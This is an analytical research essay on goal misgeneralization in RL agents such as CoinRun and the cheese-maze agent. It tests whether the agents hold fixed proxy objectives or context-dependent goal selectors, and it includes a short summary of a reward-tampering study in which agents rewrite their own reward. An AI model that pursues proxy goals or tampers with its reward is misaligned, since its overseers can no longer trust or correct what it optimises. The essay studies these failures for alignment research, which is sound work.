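A selector without limits can fit anything, just as an unlimited reward function can. Five yes-or-no features of a maze give 32 possible contexts. With two goals to choose from, there are $2^{32}$ possible selectors, more than four billion, and a sixth feature squares that number. Anyone who examines enough features after the fact will find a selector that matches the agent's record. A selector therefore supports the binding reading only if it uses few features and predicts what the agent will do in levels that were not used to find it.

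A random choice of destination would be a problem for the view that the network links context to the wrong goal. Mini and colleagues reason that if features of a maze predict the network's destination, the choice probably depends on context rather than chance, so they ran regressions on maze features. Failing to find a predictive feature is weaker evidence that the choice is random, because the analyst may have tested the wrong features.

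Repeated runs avoid this difficulty. Suppose an agent whose actions are partly random runs through each of many mazes 100 times. If it reaches the cheese in about 70 runs in every maze, the differences between the mazes don't determine which goal it pursues. If it nearly always reaches the cheese in 70% of the mazes and almost never in the others, those differences do determine the goal, even if nobody yet knows which ones matter.

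The agent's destination might depend only on distance in steps. Constant values for the cheese and the corner would then explain its choice without a selector. The binding reading requires a feature that changes the agent's destination while the length of each route and the value of where it leads stay the same.

An agent that pursues the same wrong goal in every version of the level also doesn't support this reading. If an agent ignored the coin at every distance and in every layout, one could still claim that it had a coin-seeking goal that no context activates, but that claim would predict nothing.

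Finally, the agent must still have the skills. To check this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their policies on non-distinguishing levels and on the proxy goal, which they had never used in training. The results suggested that the policies could still pursue the proxy goal in the levels where they did badly on the intended one. This rules out general incompetence, but the binding reading often also requires that the agent can still pursue the intended goal. The brief extra tuning in Shah and colleagues' definition of capability is one way to test this.

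## When the two readings predict different behaviour

Any explicit goal selector can be rewritten as a single reward function. This makes the two readings equivalent in some situations, where no experiment can choose between them, but in others they predict different behaviour.

### Writing a selector as one reward

Let $R_g(s)$ be the reward for goal $g$ in state $s$. Given a selector $h$, define

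$$R^*(c, s) = R_{h(c)}(s).$$

For the maze agent, a single reward can value the cheese in some layouts and the corner in others. An agent that maximises that reward has one fixed objective.

This agent makes the same moves as one that picks a goal with $h$ and then pursues it. Write $s'$ for the square that action $a$ leads to from $s$. The best achievable value under $R^*$ satisfies

$$V^*(c,s) = \max_a \big[R^*(c,s') + \gamma V^*(c,s')\big] = \max_a \big[R_{h(c)}(s') + \gamma V^*(c,s')\big].$$

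The context $c$ is the same on both sides of the equation, so every reward in the calculation is a reward for $h(c)$. An agent that cared only about $h(c)$ would solve the same equation, so it would assign the same values and choose the same moves.

The step works only if the context stays the same throughout the episode. The contexts then form the disconnected pieces that Hallak and colleagues describe, so the rewards $R^*$ assigns in one maze cannot affect the agent's plans in another.

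If the selector depends only on the layout and the cheese's position, we cannot tell from the agent's path which description is true. One description may still be simpler, or better predict the agent's behaviour in new mazes.

### When the context changes along the way

Other cues change as the agent moves. The cheese gets nearer or further away, and a partner may leave. If $c'$ is the context after the move, the equation becomes

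$$V^*(c,s) = \max_a \big[R_{h(c')}(s') + \gamma V^*(c',s')\big],$$

which now includes rewards for goals other than $h(c)$.

$R^*$ is still a legitimate reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023) consider contexts that depend only on the previous state, action and context. Adding such a context to the state gives an ordinary Markov decision process with the same optimal policy. That policy plans for changes of context. In one of their examples, a system asks people to rate items, and people become more willing to answer after questions about things they like. A system that plans ahead can get more answers by asking about those things first.

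An agent that re-selects its goal at every step does not plan like this. At step $k$, the planner with $R^*$ maximises the first of these sums and the re-selecting agent maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t \ge k} \gamma^{t-k} R_{h(c_t)}(s_t), \qquad\qquad \sum_{t \ge k} \gamma^{t-k} R_{h(c_k)}(s_t).$$

The planner evaluates each future step by the goal that will apply at that step, while the re-selecting agent evaluates the whole future by its current goal.

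The two readings can predict different behaviour even in a corridor of five squares. The squares are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with the cheese in square 1 and the corner in square 5. The episode ends when the agent reaches either one. A lamp is visible only from square 3, and the selector picks the cheese when the lamp is visible and the corner when it is not.

| Square | Goal selected there | Re-selecting agent | Planner with $R^*$ |
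|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | corner | moves right | moves right |
| 3 | cheese | moves left | moves right |
| 4 | corner | moves right | moves right |

Let both agents start in square 3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The re-selecting agent's goal there is the cheese, which is two steps away and worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so it moves left. In square 2 it can't see the lamp, so its goal becomes the corner and it moves right. It goes back and forth between squares 2 and 3 and never reaches either end. The planner accounts for the lamp not being visible from square 1, which means $R^*$ gives no reward for arriving there. It goes straight to the corner, which is also worth 0.81.

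If the re-selecting agent's moves are partly random, it will eventually step right from square 3 by accident and continue to the corner. An observer would then see a delay with some turning back, rather than an endless loop.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* has a richer example of the same difference. In this 2019 paper, an agent can push rocks or diamonds into a goal area. At first its reward function pays for rocks, but if the agent passes a human user, the function changes to pay for diamonds. The agent can also change the payments itself by standing on certain squares. The paper works out what agents of different designs would do:

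- An agent that maximises whatever reward is in force at each moment makes both items pay, then collects both.
- An agent that always plans with its current reward, as if that reward would never change, doesn't avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds. It may first have to remove rocks that it put in the goal area itself.
- An agent that plans with its current reward but foresees the change avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.

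The planner with $R^*$ resembles the first of these agents. Unlike a re-selecting agent, it has a reason to seek out contexts where the selected goal is easy to reach.

Reversals are a particularly suitable test for the CoinRun and maze agents because Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks, which choose each move from the current image, with no memory of earlier steps. On the binding reading, such an agent cannot choose a goal at the start and stick to it, so it selects a goal again at every step. Training discourages reversals because they delay the reward, so any that occur should appear mainly in levels unlike the training ones.

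An absence of reversals is weaker evidence. If the selector picks the cheese whenever the agent is within three steps of it, each step towards the cheese keeps the agent within that range, so it never turns round.

### Other reasons for turning back

An agent with a fixed goal can also change course. It may have learned something new, for example that a path is blocked, although this can't happen in a maze that is fully visible from the start. It may have collected one prize and gone back for another. It may also discount the future in an unusual way.

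*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a walker who sets out for a vegetarian café but turns off near the end to eat at a doughnut shop. The paper's model attributes this either to very noisy choices or to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after a delay of $d$ steps a weight of something like $1/(1+d)$. The walker's tastes favour the café throughout, but when the doughnuts are close enough, their discounted value is higher.

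*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of an agent that joins a gym and then doesn't exercise. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. Before joining, the agent values the plan at $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so it joins. Once it has joined, it values exercising at $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so it doesn't exercise. Only exponential discounting, the $\gamma^t$ that reinforcement learning normally uses, rules out such changes of mind for every sequence of rewards. Training with $\gamma^t$ doesn't guarantee that the trained network behaves as if it discounted that way in a new maze.

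The layout can rule out a two-prize utility with discounting as the explanation. The walker passes the doughnut shop on the way to the café, so both prizes get nearer at first. In a maze, however, each step past the decision square towards the corner brings the corner nearer and takes the cheese further away. If an agent preferred the corner at the decision square, any discounting that gives less weight to later rewards strengthens that preference. A two-prize utility therefore cannot explain why the agent would turn round after that square before collecting anything. Noise could explain an occasional wrong step, but not a change in the direction the agent takes most often.

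Evans and colleagues also describe a second walker, who foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. A selector combined with that kind of foresight would produce a detour instead of a reversal.

Peli and Alex point out that records of which way the agent turns at the decision square can't settle any of this, because those records cover only one moment in each maze. They recommend maps that show the agent's action probabilities in every square. The telltale pattern is two neighbouring squares, neither containing a prize, in which the most probable moves point at each other, like squares 2 and 3 in the corridor. An agent that is simply stuck can produce the same pattern. If a cue causes the pattern, it should disappear when the cue is removed and move when the cue is moved.

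### Scoring the readings where they are equivalent

When the context doesn't change during an episode, the unrestricted readings are equivalent, but researchers can still compare restricted versions. A restricted fixed objective might be a utility over two prizes, with discounting and some randomness. A restricted selector might add a single feature, such as the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. Researchers fit both to some mazes and test how well each predicts the agent's choices in others.

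In an invented example with 200 mazes, the cheese is always the same number of steps from the decision square, and so is the corner. In half of the mazes, the cheese is close to the corner in a straight line, and the agent chooses the cheese 92% of the time. In the other half, the cheese is far from the corner, and the agent chooses it 40% of the time.

A fixed utility that depends only on path length has to predict the same figure for both halves. The best figure is the average, 66%. The usual score for such predictions is the log loss, which is $-\ln p$ for each choice, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what the agent actually did. The unit is the nat. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, a confident wrong one costs a lot, and calling every choice a coin toss costs 0.69 nats. Predicting 66% throughout costs, on average,

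$$-(0.66 \ln 0.66 + 0.34 \ln 0.34) \approx 0.64.$$

A context-sensitive rule can predict that the agent will choose the cheese 92% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second. Its log loss is about 0.28 nats per choice in the first half and 0.67 in the second, averaging about 0.48. The rule gains little in the second half because a 40% choice rate makes individual choices hard to predict, even for someone who knows the exact rate.

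The difference of about 0.165 nats per choice adds up to 33 nats over 200 choices, which makes the record about 200 trillion times as probable under the context-sensitive rule. That rule also uses two numbers where the path-length rule uses one. If researchers score both rules on the mazes they used for fitting, they need to penalize extra numbers, because a more flexible rule can always fit chance variation. The Bayesian information criterion, a common penalty, subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$ nats per number for $n$ choices, or about 2.6 nats here. The context-sensitive rule's gain is far larger than the penalty for its one extra number, though the penalty for 13 extra numbers would cancel the same gain.

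This result would rule out a utility that depends only on path length, but not other fixed utilities. A utility that rewards every turn spent near the top-right corner also makes cheese close to the corner more attractive. It has to be compared with the selector on the same new mazes. If it predicts behaviour there equally well with no more parameters, the score is no reason to prefer the selector.

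Researchers who study animals already make comparisons of this kind. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated agent that switched between two goals. The agent set out for one corner of a grid, and each time it hit a barrier it had a 30% chance of changing to its other goal. Models with two goals predicted new trajectories better than models with one. A check like this is worth running before trusting the method on a network whose goals are unknown.

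Real data are harder to interpret, and better prediction alone doesn't show that an agent has several goals. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, fitted models to the paths of ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth. The log-likelihood on held-out paths (higher is better) rose from −0.871 with one goal to −0.646 with three, which they interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring. But it kept rising, to −0.521 with six. On recordings of a robot arm, it also rose with every added goal, although from the fifth onwards the new "goals" were mostly brief adjustments of the gripper.

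This design also has a flaw, because the network that assigns goals to the mouse's moves receives the current move as an input and can assign whichever goal fits it. Extra goals could then raise the score even for an agent with only one goal. A fair test of a goal selector should use only features the agent could observe before it chose.

### One higher aim and many local goals

The readings also have a hybrid. An agent that has trained on thousands of different games may do well in one it has never seen, although it can't have stored a goal for that game. On the hybrid view, it has one fixed aim, such as winning, and works out a local goal from the situation. If $G$ is the higher aim, the selector is something the agent computes:

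$$h_G(c) = \arg\max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,G \mid \text{pursue } g \text{ in } c\,\big].$$

Critics reply that "winning" may be just a label for many separate goals. Suppose a game looks like a race but gives the prize to whoever finishes last. Until the agent gets some feedback, it cannot know what winning requires, so it can only rely on what worked in similar-looking games, as an agent with a learned selector would.

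Human goals can have a common origin without serving a common aim. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people tend to care more about things like food and love, as Langosco and colleagues note. Someone whose other goals all served the aim of having descendants would drop everything to use an easy way to have more, but people who learn of one usually don't.

The best way to tell the hybrid from a learned selector is therefore to give the agent new information about which items earn reward. Suppose an agent was trained in blue-walled mazes that contained only cheese and red-walled mazes that contained only grapes. Both items earned reward, and a counter showed the score. The test would then place the agent, with no further changes to its network, in mazes that contain several of each item at equal distances, where only one kind of item raises the counter.

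| View | Effect of wall colour | Effect of the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective | none | none |
| Binding | decides which item the agent seeks | none |
| Hybrid | at most decides the first attempt | makes the agent switch to the item that pays |

An agent with a fixed utility may prefer one item or like both equally, but its preference doesn't change with the wall colour. The hybrid agent may start with the wrong item, then correct itself.

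The test works only if the agent can detect that reaching a destination brought no reward. The CoinRun and maze agents have no memory of earlier steps, so they can't learn from a missing reward unless it is visible in the current image. The cultural-transmission agent is a better candidate because, according to Shah and colleagues, it receives its past reward as an input.

### Tests for each case

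Four tests can be applied to the published cases, although few cases have the data for all of them.

1. Vary the context while keeping path costs equal. Researchers should compare levels in which the step counts to each destination are the same but the layout or the position of the prize differs. If the agent's choices differ, path length alone can't explain them. It is better to record the agent's first move at the decision square than whether it arrives, as Peli and Alex do when they edit mazes by hand, because a partly random agent is more likely to go astray on a long path.
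2. Look for reversals. If the agent turns back beyond the decision square before it has collected anything, and does so consistently, its goal probably changes with its position. Such a reversal counts against both a two-prize utility and a planner with $R^*$.
3. Alter the cue alone. This means changing one suspected feature in an otherwise identical level. Langosco and colleagues did so when they let the CoinRun agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, which separates "move right" from "go to the wall". A partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order is a similar test for the cultural-transmission agent. If the agent can observe its rewards, researchers should also watch whether it corrects itself, as the hybrid view predicts.
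4. Predict unseen contexts. Researchers should fix the rule in advance, then score it on new kinds of level. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this standard to fixed rewards. It infers a reward from an expert's behaviour in some environments and measures the worst result in others. In one set of mazes, the expert values the same three squares throughout while added walls lengthen the way to them or block it completely. If a single inferred reward carries over to new levels as well as a selector does, the selector adds nothing.

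## CoinRun: does the agent ever pursue the coin?

CoinRun looks like the worst case for the binding reading, because a goal selector would explain nothing if the agent runs right in every level and never pursues the coin. But one of Langosco and colleagues' results suggests that the coin may attract the agent somewhat, and later experiments provide evidence on whether it does.

### The game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character collects it, dies, or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

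Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random place the agent could reach.

The agent generally ignored the moved coin but still picked it up in many levels, because it bumps into things as it runs through a level. The number of coins collected is therefore weak evidence by itself that the agent pursues them. We need to know whether it collects more coins than it would if it couldn't see them.

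### Coins collected by accident

Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. For comparison, they worked out how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would do the same. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, even when none of its training levels had a randomly placed coin. Taken at face value, this means that the agent sometimes goes for the coin, which we wouldn't expect if its only goal were to move right.

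The miss rate could also be lower with a visible coin because the agent dies or gets stuck more often. Suppose that in 100 levels with an invisible coin, the agent collects 55 coins, reaches the end without the coin 40 times, and dies or gets stuck 5 times. If seeing a coin in an odd place disrupts its jumps, it might die or get stuck 10 times instead. If it still collects 55 coins, it reaches the end without one 35 times, so the miss rate falls from 40% to 35% even though the agent collects no more coins. Langosco and colleagues measured deaths and stuck agents on levels like the training ones, so their figures don't rule this out.

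Shah and colleagues made a more direct comparison when they repeated the experiment. They trained agents from ten random starting points, ran each for 1,000 episodes, and found that the rewards were nearly identical whether the coin was visible or invisible. Since only the coin gives reward, the reward measures how often the agents reach it, and deaths don't distort the comparison in the same way. They concluded that their agent probably hits coins at random on its way to the end.

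Their setup differed from the original. They used another training algorithm and a network with some memory, and they dropped each coin until it landed on something solid. Each result could therefore be right for its own agent. But Shah and colleagues' comparison bears more directly on whether the agent pursues the coin, and it gives no sign that it does.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard *CoinRun* agent in the same way as Langosco and colleagues and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A much cruder baseline, which switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, collected it in 55.50%.

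The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too big to be luck. If the baseline also played 50,000 levels, chance would typically produce a gap of only about 0.3 points. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent does better because it has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

This is plausible, since a character that dies halfway through a level can't touch a coin in the second half. If both agents touch the same share of the coins they pass, the trained agent needs to pass only about 7% more coins to account for the whole gap. The gap seems small for an agent with so much practice at staying alive. Perhaps its cleaner jumps carry it over coins that a clumsier character would bump into. Comparing two agents with different skills can't separate these effects, so the 3.63 points are poor evidence either way about whether the agent pursues the coin.

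Armstrong and colleagues' examples are more informative. In one level, the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin visible behind it. The agent has nothing more to gain on the right, so it should turn back if it puts even a small value on the coin.

The standard agent might lack the skill to go back for a coin, because levels that always run from left to right give little practice at it. But another agent did go back in the same situation. It uses a proprietary method called ACE, which infers two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for going right. After a person chose the coin reward, the agent trained for 100,000 more steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the reward. It then collected 71.70% of the coins, after extra training only 1/2,000 as long as the standard agent's full training. The two agents are not identical,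 but the ACE agent's quick improvement suggests that an agent trained on ordinary levels already has most of the skill it needs to reach moved coins. By Shah and colleagues' definition, that makes the standard agent's failure one of goals rather than capability.

### Moving a few coins in training

Agents learn to pursue the coin if its position varies during training. Langosco and colleagues found that agents ignored the coin much less often when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels, and even less often when that share was higher.

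It is a little surprising that moving the coin in 2% of training levels makes such a difference. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent missed the coin in about 41% of levels with moved coins, so if 2% of training levels have moved coins, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most about 0.8% of the available reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training could leave the proxy goal in place when the loss is that small, but in CoinRun it mostly didn't.

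Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of every training level. The trained agent pursued coins anywhere, including near the start. This counts against a strong form of the idea that agents tie goals to the contexts where they earned reward. An agent that had learned "pursue the coin when you are near the right end" would have done equally well in training but ignored coins elsewhere.

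These results come from agents trained differently from the original, so we can't use them to determine whether the original agent has a coin-seeking goal that some rare context would activate. They do show that the network can learn to pursue the coin from few examples.

### Direction or wall

If the original agent isn't pursuing the coin, it could be trying to reach the end wall or to go right. Both objectives require the same moves in any ordinary level, because the wall stops the character. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two objectives by making the end wall permeable.

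| Objective | Moved coin, solid end wall | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | turns aside for the coin | turns aside for the coin |
| Reach the wall | runs to the wall | stops at the wall, or comes back to it |
| Move right | runs to the wall and keeps pushing | goes through and carries on |

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and went through it every time, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%. The result is also evidence against the common description of the agent as heading for the coin's original location, because it ran straight past that location. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a short write-up of a summer-school discussion, notes that the two goals would also lead to different behavior if the level ended somewhere other than the right-hand edge.

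The critic assigns high value to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In a typical run with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept going.

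The actor and the critic are separate output networks on top of a shared image-processing network. In ordinary training levels, moving right usually brings the character closer to the wall, so a critic that assigns high value to the wall tends to reinforce moves to the right. The actor can then learn to move right without learning to reach the wall. Training never corrected this because the wall was solid and the episode ended at the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

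The disagreement between the actor and the critic matters for anyone trying to find an agent's goal by looking inside it. A researcher who took the critic's values as the agent's objective would have wrongly predicted 114 times that the agent would stop at the wall. The disagreement is still consistent with the fixed-objective reading, which describes behaviour, because the actor controls behaviour. It doesn't support the binding reading either, because the actor and the critic favour different things in the same context.

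### Does the network notice the coin?

An agent can't pursue a coin it doesn't detect, so it would help to know whether information about the coin reaches the part of the network that chooses actions. Studies of CoinRun agents have reached different conclusions about this.

*Understanding RL Vision* examined an agent trained for about 2 billion steps on the original version of the game. It found a feature in the third of five convolutional layers (the layers that process the image) that responds to coins and affects the critic's output. The critic's estimate of the chance of completing the level once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

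That shape was next to a wall, as the coin is in every ordinary level. If the coin feature responds strongly only to coins beside walls, a coin in the middle of a level may have little effect on the rest of the network. This is only a guess from one incident, but it would help explain why Langosco and colleagues' critic didn't react to coins. They also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's output. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though they caution that the coin might still matter somewhat.

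*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this indirectly by letting a standard CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever it was unsure which action to take. In levels with moved coins, the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall and rarely when it came to the coin. This fits "move right" well, since in training the agent never had to act at an end wall without a coin beside it.

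Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on levels with moved coins to decide when the expert should take over. One received the raw image of the game and called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features. It called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and it tended to do so near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin.

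If Trinh and colleagues are right, that agent can't be using a selector that depends on seeing the coin. But a controller may ignore available information, especially when asking for help near ledges already works well. They had also used features from the network's second-to-last layer in an earlier test, whereas *Understanding RL Vision* found its coin feature much earlier in the network. The two findings would be compatible if the network detects coins and then discards the information before it chooses an action. Researchers could check this by training a simple classifier at each layer to detect whether a coin is in view.

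Other interpretability work doesn't address the choice between the coin and the right-hand end. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, studies how a CoinRun agent represents saws and chasms. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five agents trained on only 10 levels, too few to expect them to play new levels well.

### The test nobody has published

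The description "move right without getting killed" predicts most of what the CoinRun agent does, including going past the coin, going through a permeable wall, and jumping repeatedly against a solid one. Reading the behavior as an error in linking context to goal is useful here only if the agent collects coins more often in some contexts than it would by running into them by chance.

No one has published a regression that tests this by predicting, level by level, whether the CoinRun agent turns aside for the coin. Researchers ran a similar regression on the cheese-maze agent.

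Averages can hide occasional pursuit of the coin. Suppose the agent pursues the coin in one level in twenty, and this raises its chance of collecting the coin in those levels by 20 percentage points. Its overall rate would rise by only 1 point. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.7 points, even with 10,000 episodes for the visible coin and 10,000 for the invisible one, as in Shah and colleagues' ten runs combined. Nearly identical averages are therefore strong evidence that the agent doesn't generally pursue the coin, but only weak evidence that it never does.

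A better design would run the same agent through the same level twice, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible, and compare its action probabilities from the moment the coin comes into view. Hazards and chance contact would then affect both runs equally. The regression could test whether the difference depends on the coin's height, its distance from the agent, the presence of a ledge, or how far out of its way the agent must go to reach it. Researchers would then need to check the result on new levels.

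Researchers could also test whether the agent pursues the coin by editing its network. *Understanding RL Vision* describes an edit to an agent's weights that made it partly blind to saws and raised the share of levels it failed because of saws from 0.37% to 12.76%. A similar edit to the coin feature should leave the agent's route unchanged if the coin plays no part in its choices.

Researchers could first place a coin beside a wall in the middle of a level, because this resembles the scene that preceded every reward in training. The wall should be away from the agent's usual route, so that reaching the coin requires a detour. Researchers could then move the coin away from the wall while keeping the detour the same length. If the agent took the detour only when the coin was beside the wall, neither "move right" nor valuing the coin equally in every context would fully explain its behavior.

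## The maze agent: what decides between cheese and corner

The published regression on the cheese maze covers a different agent from the one in most retellings.

### Two maze agents

Langosco and colleagues trained one agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner. A single wrong goal, reaching that corner, is enough to explain why the agent kept going there after they moved the cheese.

They trained another agent with the cheese on a random free square in the top-right five-by-five block. In new mazes, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top right. Mini and colleagues studied this second agent, and their results are the main evidence for the binding reading. (A third agent, which chose a yellow gem over a red line, faced a choice between two objects rather than between an object and a place.)

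The two cheese agents have the same kind of network and do the same task. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, the agent starts at the bottom left, and it sees the whole maze at every step. The second agent reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, so its failures elsewhere aren't due to too little training. It also detects cheese in unfamiliar places, since some channels inside its network track the cheese's position as that position changes.

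### What happens as the training region grows

The two agents belong to a series of 15 networks. Langosco and colleagues trained network $n$ with the cheese somewhere in the top-right $n \times n$ block, for $n$ from 1 to 15, and then tested it with the cheese anywhere. Networks trained with larger blocks reached the cheese more often, but location kept influencing them until the block was quite large. This somewhat surprised Langosco and colleagues, because going to the corner is an imperfect way to find cheese that moves around a block.

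At the small end of the series, Mini and colleagues found that networks 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the top-right five-by-five block. In a two-by-two block, the cheese is usually within a step or two of the corner, so an agent that heads for the corner has little left to learn. Network 15 still misses the cheese occasionally, according to Alex, who supervised the maze study. This would be odd if the agent had either a fixed corner goal or a fixed cheese goal, because a 15-by-15 block covers the whole of many mazes.

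Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of the maze, leaving the cheese in the top-left corner in most training levels and moving it in the rest. Agents with standard training kept misgeneralizing until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of levels. When they confined the moved cheese to a block around the corner, agents with standard training did badly at every block size. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position in every training level. Both how often and how far the cheese moves seem to matter.

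Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested policies on 122 cheese positions in one maze, keeping the walls and starting square the same. Many policies reached the cheese in some positions but not in others, and even some policies trained with more advanced methods had scattered "blind spots". Since only the cheese moved, its position must have made the difference. But moving the cheese also changes the length of the path to it, so a map of successes can't show whether the agent responds to path length or to something else.

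### The decision-square study

To separate these influences, Mini and colleagues ran the five-by-five agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes with the cheese inside the five-by-five block, and mazes where the agent has no choice to make because there is no decision square. This left 5,239.

In the paper, the 71.4% baseline is the accuracy of always predicting that the agent reaches the cheese. Peli and Alex describe it as the accuracy of guessing either "always cheese" or "never cheese", but both guesses can't be right 71.4% of the time. The first write-up by Mini and colleagues supports the paper's definition, since it reports that the agent got the cheese in 69.1% of the mazes with a decision square. The agent is famous for going to the wrong place, but it reached the cheese in about 3,740 of the 5,239 mazes where it had to choose.

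In some of the remaining mazes, the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner. Mini and colleagues at first dismissed these mazes as exceptions, but later concluded that the agent's goals are richer than "get the cheese" plus "go to the top right". Strictly, then, the regression predicts only whether the agent reaches the cheese.

They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of maze features $x_i$ into a probability:

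$$P(\text{reaches cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots)}}.$$

A negative coefficient $b_i$ means the agent is less likely to reach the cheese when the feature is larger. Each time, the researchers fitted the coefficients on 80% of the mazes and measured accuracy on the other 20%.

Ten of the 11 features they tried were distances between landmarks, measured either in steps along the path or in a straight line. Six of the 11 beat the baseline on their own:

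| Distance used alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to top-right 5×5 block | 77.5% |
| Straight line, cheese to corner square | 77.3% |
| Straight line, cheese to decision square | 76.1% |
| Steps, cheese to decision square | 75.4% |
| Steps, cheese to top-right 5×5 block | 73.5% |
| Steps, cheese to corner square | 73.2% |

All six had negative coefficients, so the agent was more likely to reach cheese that was nearby or close to the corner. The distances from the decision square to the corner did slightly worse than the baseline.

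Mini and colleagues then combined three distances in one regression and reached 82.4% accuracy. The last column below gives the accuracy after removing each distance in turn.

| Distance | Coefficient | Variance inflation factor | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to corner square | −1.405 | 1.05 | 75.9% |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 4.64 | 81.9% |
| Straight line, decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 4.66 | 81.7% |

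They warn against reading much into the size of the coefficients and rely mainly on their signs.

### Checks for correlated distances

Cheese that is many steps from the decision square also tends to be far from it in a straight line. The two distances have a correlation of 0.886, so it is hard to tell from a regression which one matters, and a coefficient can come out with the wrong sign.

The variance inflation factor measures this problem. A value of 1 means a feature is unrelated to the others, and values above 4 are a common warning sign. At 4.66, the uncertainty in a coefficient is about 2.2 times what it would be without the correlation. By this measure, both distances from the decision square to the cheese are doubtful, but the distance from the cheese to the corner is not.

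Peli and Alex chose the three distances by putting all six successful ones into a single regression and checking whose coefficients stayed clearly negative. That regression reached 84.1%. The three they kept had coefficients of −2.522, −1.200 and −0.523, while the others came out at −0.003, 0.282 and 1.142. (The paper prints the third coefficient as +0.523, probably by mistake, since its text counts that distance among those that never changed sign.)

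They also ran regressions on 200 random subsets of the features. The coefficients on the two distances from the decision square to the cheese kept their signs every time. According to the paper, the coefficient on the distance from the cheese to the corner did too, but Peli and Alex's own post reports that its sign flipped a few times. It probably flipped because some subsets also included the distance from the cheese to the five-by-five block, which is almost the same measurement.

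### The argument from path length

A utility function with fixed values for the cheese and the corner depends only on the number of steps to each, so it can't explain why straight-line distance still has an effect when path length is held constant.

The paper bases its argument on the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and concludes that visual closeness "perceptually" activates the pursuit of cheese. Of the three distances, this is the weakest predictor. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, and did not lower it at all in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Peli and Alex also tried to edit mazes by hand so that only this distance changed, but such edits are hard to make and gave mixed results. The effect of this distance was also the only one that Alex, drawing on shard theory, had proposed testing before the project began.

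The evidence for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner is much stronger. Removing it lowers accuracy by 6.5 points, and it hardly correlates with the other two distances. In one maze described by Mini and colleagues, the agent makes a four-square detour to pick up cheese near the top right, but in another it doesn't go two squares out of its way for cheese far from the top right. A fixed-value agent that accepts the longer detour should also accept the shorter one, unless the corner is much closer in the second maze. That is unlikely, because the decision square in the second maze is only two steps from the cheese, which is far from the corner.

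The three-distance regression leaves out the number of steps to the corner, but if the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner were merely standing in for it, the effect would have the opposite sign. When the cheese is far from the corner, the decision square usually is too, so a discounting agent should be more inclined to take the cheese, whereas the real agent is less inclined to.

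Peli and Alex's figures also allow a direct check. In a maze without loops, the route from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square, so its length is $d_c + d_k$, where $d_c$ and $d_k$ are the numbers of steps from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner. When they added this total to the three distances, accuracy rose to 84.1%, and the coefficient on the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner moved further from zero, from −1.405 to −2.181.

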